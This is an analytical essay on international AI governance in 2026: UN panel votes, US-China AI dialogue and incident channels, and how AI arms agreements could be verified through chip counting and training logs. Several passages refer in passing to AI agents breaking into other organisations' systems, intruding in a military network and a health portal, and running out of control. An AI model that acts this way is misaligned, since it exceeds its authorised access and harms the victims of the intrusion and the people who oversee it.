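Countries cannot plan a joint response to a threat if they disagree about whether it exists. The UN panel warned that AI makes persuasive material easier to produce and target, which can gradually weaken public trust. In March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's members that he had seen in his years in politics how quickly fear takes hold when facts are missing or distorted (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

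Researchers have documented large volumes of synthetic images and text, including in the wars described earlier, but have not shown that they have reduced trust in bodies such as the WHO. Trust was already low in many places for other reasons, some of them the fault of governments. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that, after the ruse became public, childhood vaccination fell by 23 to 39 percent in areas with strong support for Islamist parties compared with areas where support was weak.

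Rivalry between the United States and China also led to health disinformation before language models were widely used. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discourage Filipinos from taking Chinese vaccines. People ran that campaign, but AI would make similar ones cheaper and allow many more governments to run them.

AI can also weaken people's false beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result may not apply to governments that distrust a rival's health data, because the participants had agreed to the conversation and such governments have better reasons for doubt than most conspiracy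 theorists.

The UN panel is meant to give governments a common set of facts about AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. But politics still affected the appointment of its members. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said had links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

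### From consensus to divided votes

The UN's recent decisions on civilian AI show cooperation getting harder, though not at a steady rate.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe AI | Consensus | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on access to AI | Consensus | Joined |
| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Consensus | Did not force a vote |
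| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue, in committee | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Objected |

In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 states backed the Chinese one, which urged help for developing countries. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025, with support from China, the European Union and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries.

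By February 2026 the United States had turned against both, calling them a significant overreach of the UN's powers, and it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, so the vote did not split countries into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

A few days later the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, which closed a summit on AI held from 16 to 20 February. China and Russia signed too. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two organisations as signatories, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 endorsements in all. A year earlier, in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a similar declaration. The New Delhi text calls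 for secure and trustworthy AI but commits nobody to anything specific, which probably explains why so many rivals could sign it.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, not a minister. The meeting was more useful for countries that want to make their rules compatible than for restraining the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. Chatham House says the process cannot bind either of them. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, but the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

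The November vote divided even the panel's supporters. Russia proposed the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) says that Brazil, India and China voted for it and reports 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN, and says that the United States and the European Union objected. The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so it was hardly objecting to the panel itself. CNews reports that Western countries particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing a monopoly in AI. Russia's sponsorship may also have reduced support for the draft, given the war in Ukraine. The General Assembly will take up the text in December.

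AI is only part of the reason for this decline. In August 2025, on the same day the Assembly created the panel by consensus, the United States cast the only vote against a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the UN. An administration that opposes the UN's work on many subjects would probably have resisted an AI panel even if China had no AI industry, but competition with China gave it a further reason.

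### What AI can do for shared problems

Weather forecasting is a good example of AI and international cooperation helping each other. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast model produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. The Centre, which 35 states support, put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures.

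These models learn from decades of observations that countries exchanged, including during the Cold War. Google and the Chinese company Huawei both trained theirs on the Centre's free archive, and the Centre then published forecasts from both models on its website. The trade restrictions that the United States imposed on Huawei in 2019 did not prevent this.

Poorer countries can benefit from AI weather forecasting without a supercomputer, because a trained model needs little computing power to run. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. Better forecasts help people adapt to a changing climate, but they don't settle who should cut emissions, which is the hard part of climate diplomacy.

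AI's record in detecting outbreaks is more mixed. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system in Boston, detected reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan but rated their seriousness only 3 out of 5. ProMED, a human-run network, sent a more detailed alert about half an hour later. Chinese officials took another three weeks to confirm that the disease spread between humans. Faster software abroad could not have removed that delay. An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, at one point predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as American health authorities recorded.

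The UN panel credits AI with speeding up vaccine development and giving early warning of food shortages, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. A country that can make vaccines faster may find it easier to share them, since hoarding is most tempting when supplies are short. This is only a hope so far. During the pandemic, rich countries bought far more Covid-19 vaccine than they needed while others waited.

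AI may also help mediators. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements that small groups of people in Britain might agree on, then revise them in response to the groups' criticism. Across tests with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. The participants were strangers discussing public policy, with no army or territory at stake. In 2020 the UN used simpler software to put questions to about 1,000 Libyans at once and group their answers. This let ordinary people be heard during peace talks, but the elections planned for the following year never took place. A government at war would want to know who had built the mediator's model and who could read what the government typed into it.

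### Whether danger or parity brings rivals together

Some writers expect rivalry itself to produce cooperation. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that rough parity between the United States and China is probably necessary for global rules on AI, and that the two countries are now close to it. On this view, a country far ahead sees no reason to accept limits, and one far behind suspects that any limits will keep it there. The article cites nuclear weapons, which the United States used only while no other country had them and which the superpowers later agreed to control.

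Nuclear history suggests that rivals can cooperate without parity. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had more than five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By then each could do the other terrible harm, and the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them both. The current talks on AI do not require parity either. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump feels free to approve them because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

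Rival states have cooperated successfully against shared dangers. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States provided money and experts, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. For much of that time the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, so the cooperation did not depend on the rivals becoming trustworthy.

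Covid-19 threatened every country, yet the American and Chinese governments spent much of 2020 blaming each other for it. Rivals probably cooperate more easily when they agree on the cause of a problem, when neither has to admit fault, and when somebody has already worked out what to do. Chatham House makes the last point about AI in its research on crises, which finds that governments tend to use existing mechanisms rather than invent new ones. In 2016, for example, countries agreed quite quickly on a treaty amendment to phase out a group of gases that warm the climate, because a full draft had existed for years.

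In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Washington was tightening its chip rules at the time, so competition in one area has not ruled out cooperation in another. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that its value would depend on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs the channel on each side.

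## What states have agreed on AI and why verification is hard

No treaty specifically limits what states may do with AI in war. The United States and China agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Many states have endorsed broader principles. None of these arrangements lets one state check what another is doing. This checking, called verification, is harder for AI than for missiles because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see valuable secrets. For now, governments mostly rely on confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines. These measures are usually voluntary, and they lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons.

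### How inspection can defeat an agreement

Building arms, like fighting a war, wastes resources that rivals could save by agreement. If two rivals each build 100 missiles, neither may be any safer than if both had stopped at 50. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom make such deals because inspection has to be open enough to show that a state is complying, but not so open that it threatens the inspected state's security. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

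Iraq shows how verification can go wrong. Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. It had a reason to, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected him. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services. The US government took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam was acting at least partly out of fear for his life.

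Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 to a state, getting caught costs it 30, and p is the chance of getting caught:

Value of cheating = 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once p exceeds 25 percent. If we also assume that a working agreement saves each state 5, neither will accept inspections that harm it by more than 5.

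| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm from exposed secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles: photograph from space | 10% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Missiles: visit declared bases | 30% | 3 | Agreement works |
| Missiles: go anywhere | 90% | 12 | States refuse |
| AI: visit data centres | 10% | 3 | Cheating pays |
| AI: read what the chips are running | 60% | 12 | States refuse |

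For missiles there is a level of inspection that both sides can accept. For AI, in this example, there is none.

Negotiators have sometimes found a level of inspection that both sides could accept where none seemed to exist. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, whose first stage looked much like that of a missile the treaty allowed. American inspectors therefore lived outside the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, where they could measure and X-ray what came out without having to enter the production halls. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are attempts to find a similar arrangement for computers.

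### Uses that look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so this alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that control also depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely integrated, closer inspection reveals more secrets. Cooperation is hardest when both are true.

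Military use of AI is hard to verify because the same model in the same data centre can plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. To find out which, an inspector would have to read the requests, and those would include the private business of many companies as well as any military plans.

States may also delay limiting a new weapon because they do not yet know who will gain from it. In 1899 a conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had argued that balloons might later become accurate enough to make war less destructive. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes looked useful, and France, Germany and Russia were among the powers that did not sign.

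A weapon is easier to give up before armies depend on it, so waiting makes a ban harder to agree. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had used on any scale. It is too late for such an early ban on AI that helps choose targets, because the United States has already used Maven for this in Iran. A ban on AI that orders a nuclear launch may still be possible, since no state is known to rely on such a system.

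### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because making the most advanced ones requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A data centre with 1,000 chips needs about as much power as a large office building and could be housed in one.

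Even a government that tries to control AI chips may not know how many have been smuggled abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A treaty would start from an equally uncertain count of the world's existing chips.

Counting chips also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 440 in three years. A treaty that banned runs above a fixed size would permit more capable models every year unless the parties kept lowering the limit, and each change would require a new negotiation.

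The finished model is much harder to count. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers that training produces, might take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. A country could hand over one copy and keep another. An inspector who found the weights could test what the model can do, but would not learn from them what an army uses it for.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is even harder to check. An inspector would need to see the software in a country's nuclear command system, and no government would allow that, because a rival that learned of a flaw in the software might be able to disable the system. The government could also install a different version after the inspection.

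### What a chip could prove

If inspectors cannot read everything a chip does, the chip might report a few facts about itself. Its location is a simple one. Suppose a chip holds a secret key and a trusted server sends it a question that can be answered only with that key. If the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help catch smuggling, but it would not show what the chip is computing.

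Yonadav Shavit went further in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep a log of how they trained each model. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, match the saved weights to a log, and repeat short stretches of training to check that the log was accurate. They would also need to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

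Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If a country has declared a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a banned training run, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Picking one exposes the run only if the chip has saved a useful record and nobody has tampered with it. If the country runs the training on 10,000 chips it never declared, inspectors have no chance of picking one, however many declared chips they check.

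In the earlier example, this would raise the chance of catching a cheat without raising the harm from exposed secrets. It works best for checking the size of a training run and much less well for checking how a model is used afterwards. A finished model can run on far fewer chips, and a question about submarine tracking looks like any other computation.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) surveyed six ways of verifying an AI agreement, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually combine these into a reliable system, but that engineers had not yet built or seriously tested many of the parts. Whistleblowers may be the most useful in the near term because they need no new hardware and can report what a model is for. But they are least likely to come forward where governments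 punish them most severely.

Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed putting location tracking in exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in one of its products. Nvidia said there were none. A chip that can send data to an inspector might also send it to a spy or let someone switch the chip off, so China and the United States would each want proof that the other's chips could do neither. Both might accept a jointly designed monitoring device that they could take apart, but they have not agreed to build one.

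### AI as an inspector

AI can also help to verify agreements about other weapons. In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues used image-recognition software to look for anti-aircraft missile sites, which have a distinctive layout, in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. People using the software searched the area in 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours without it, and were about as accurate.

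The international organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses a network of seismic stations and has to distinguish possible explosions from a great many earthquakes. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth built a statistical model for this and reported in 2013 that it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the software then in use. Seismic monitoring reveals almost nothing about a country except its tremors, so it largely avoids the trade-off between openness and security.

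Software that counts mobile launchers in satellite images for a treaty could also help an attacker find them. The aerial photography that Moscow refused in 1955 posed a similar risk. A state might therefore oppose better monitoring even if it intends to comply with the treaty.

AI is also a poor replacement for the inspections that ended with New START. Under that treaty, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. A satellite image shows at most the closed lid of the silo, and software can't count warheads that aren't in the image. If a program reports a violation, the accused state will ask who trained it and on what data. Governments would probably accept using AI to decide where people should look more easily than using it to judge compliance.

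### What states have promised

Governments have made promises on AI, but they do not have to prove they are keeping them. None of the texts in the table is legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Date | Text | Main promise or principle | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Use military AI responsibly | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
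| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | 58 states by late 2024, led by the United States, without China or Russia |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Includes human control of nuclear decisions and the steps that inform them | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
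| December 2024 | UN resolution on military AI | International law applies to it | 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against |
| Late 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Human control over nuclear command systems | A large majority, with the United States and Russia against |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Human responsibility for AI weapons | 35 of 85 states present, without the United States or China |

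Support from the leading military powers has weakened. The United States and China endorsed the first REAIM text but not the third. However, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in November 2026 backing international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad.

The first version of the American Political Declaration, from February 2023, said states should keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version states endorsed in November left this clause out. The clause came back in the Seoul blueprint, which China did not endorse.

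Two months after Seoul, China accepted a narrower commitment. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American account of the meeting in Lima, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers that decision but not the steps that inform it. People often describe it as broader than it is. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement would rule out a warning system that used AI to sort satellite data, which the leaders' actual statement does not prohibit.

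The Lima statement followed a failed meeting on AI between the American and Chinese governments in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He called the Lima statement a breakthrough because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

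### The autumn of 2026

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange in the new US-China talks took place in September, under the two countries' mechanism for economic consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, while the officials who would have to judge an intrusion into a military network work in other parts of government. This arrangement gave AI senior attention, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could stop the talks.

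Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts, in which both governments promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another round of talks. The White House said the talks would come by November, while Beijing said in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would provide.

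The November round of US-China AI talks was supposed to settle such questions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, describes the likely agenda. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

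As late as 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of talks for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and there is no public evidence that the channel works or that anyone has used it.

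The two militaries held separate talks. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November in Washington. Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times (2026). These talks are more likely to prevent a collision off Taiwan, but the published accounts don't show that they covered AI.

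A memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing disclosed after Xi's visit in September, remained unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to disagreement within the US administration.

Trump, Xi and Putin promised talks on nuclear risks in their Shenzhen declaration of 19 November and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers had issued the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Kimball told The Korea Times that repeating it was positive but much more than rhetoric was needed. At the summit, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries.

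The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's account of the meeting says AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

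The two governments could also easily keep the promise without changing anything, since a general who approves a whole campaign in advance is involved in it even if software then picks every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have yet to say what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

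### Rules for ships that do not want to collide

Lonergan suggests judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. She argues that they are not arms control, because they change neither side's power and include no verification or enforcement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is perhaps the most successful example. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and specified signals for ships to use. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued even when relations were very bad.

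The agreement did not require either navy to give up ships or reveal secrets. Each captain could also see whether the other was following the rules, so the agreement was largely self-verifying. Most importantly, the rules dealt with collisions that neither side wanted. They did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in February 1988, after the warships had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

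An agreement on AI incidents would share some of these advantages, since neither government wants a runaway agent to start a crisis. But AI incidents are harder to detect than incidents at sea. A captain can see a destroyer cross his bow, while Australia did not notice the intruder in its health portal.

### When nobody answers

A hotline is useful if it lets a government explain something alarming before its rival reacts. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for a strike force entering the war.

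The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone for about 12 hours. China suspended several military channels after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

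The problems with crisis channels between the United States and China have been political rather than technical. Chinese officers have little authority to discuss an incident before political leaders decide what to say. Many in Beijing also think that safety measures make American patrols near China's coast more comfortable, and so more frequent. The channels have tended to close when tension was highest, because China cuts contacts to show displeasure. It could likewise close an AI channel run by finance officials in response to a chip rule.

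An AI incident channel might do better, because an incident could start on either side and Beijing needs to be able to explain one as much as Washington does. Patrols near China's coast, by contrast, are an American activity that China wants to stop. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks such a channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how it protects sensitive information.

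### What an incident channel would have to carry

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel could have to handle accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that if either affected a nuclear command system, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly.

An accident and an attack can produce the same message. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a military network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It calls Washington, which says it was an accident. If Washington would say this 95 percent of the time after an accident and perhaps 80 percent of the time after an attack, Beijing's estimate that it was an accident should rise only from 50 to 54 percent.

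A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much more convincing, because an attacker would rarely send one. If Washington would send an early warning after half of its accidents but only 5 percent of its attacks, receiving one should raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that the incident was an accident from 50 to 91 percent. The channel is therefore most valuable for reporting one's own accidents quickly and least valuable for answering accusations.

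Triolo says that before either government could send such a warning, it would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and he suggests that dedicated technical staff run the channel. He expects that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would meet the threshold. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

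Chan's higher threshold would be easier to agree on and would spare officials a stream of trivial reports. But if the line is almost never used, there may be nobody competent to answer when a call comes. The lower threshold would give officials practice with small incidents and let each side learn how often the other's accounts were true. The annual naval meetings did something similar. The drawback of the lower threshold is that a rival would learn something from each report about how an American or Chinese model fails.

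Critics are right that such measures restrain nothing. A country can report every accident promptly and still build whatever AI it likes, and a leader who wants a confrontation can ignore the telephone. Governments might also cite the channel as a reason to do nothing more. That would matter most if a stricter agreement were possible, but few people who follow the talks think one is. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

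The domestic half of the system does not depend on China. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and a New York law with a 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly cover incidents that cause or threaten serious harm, so a breach like the one at Medicare might not have to be reported.
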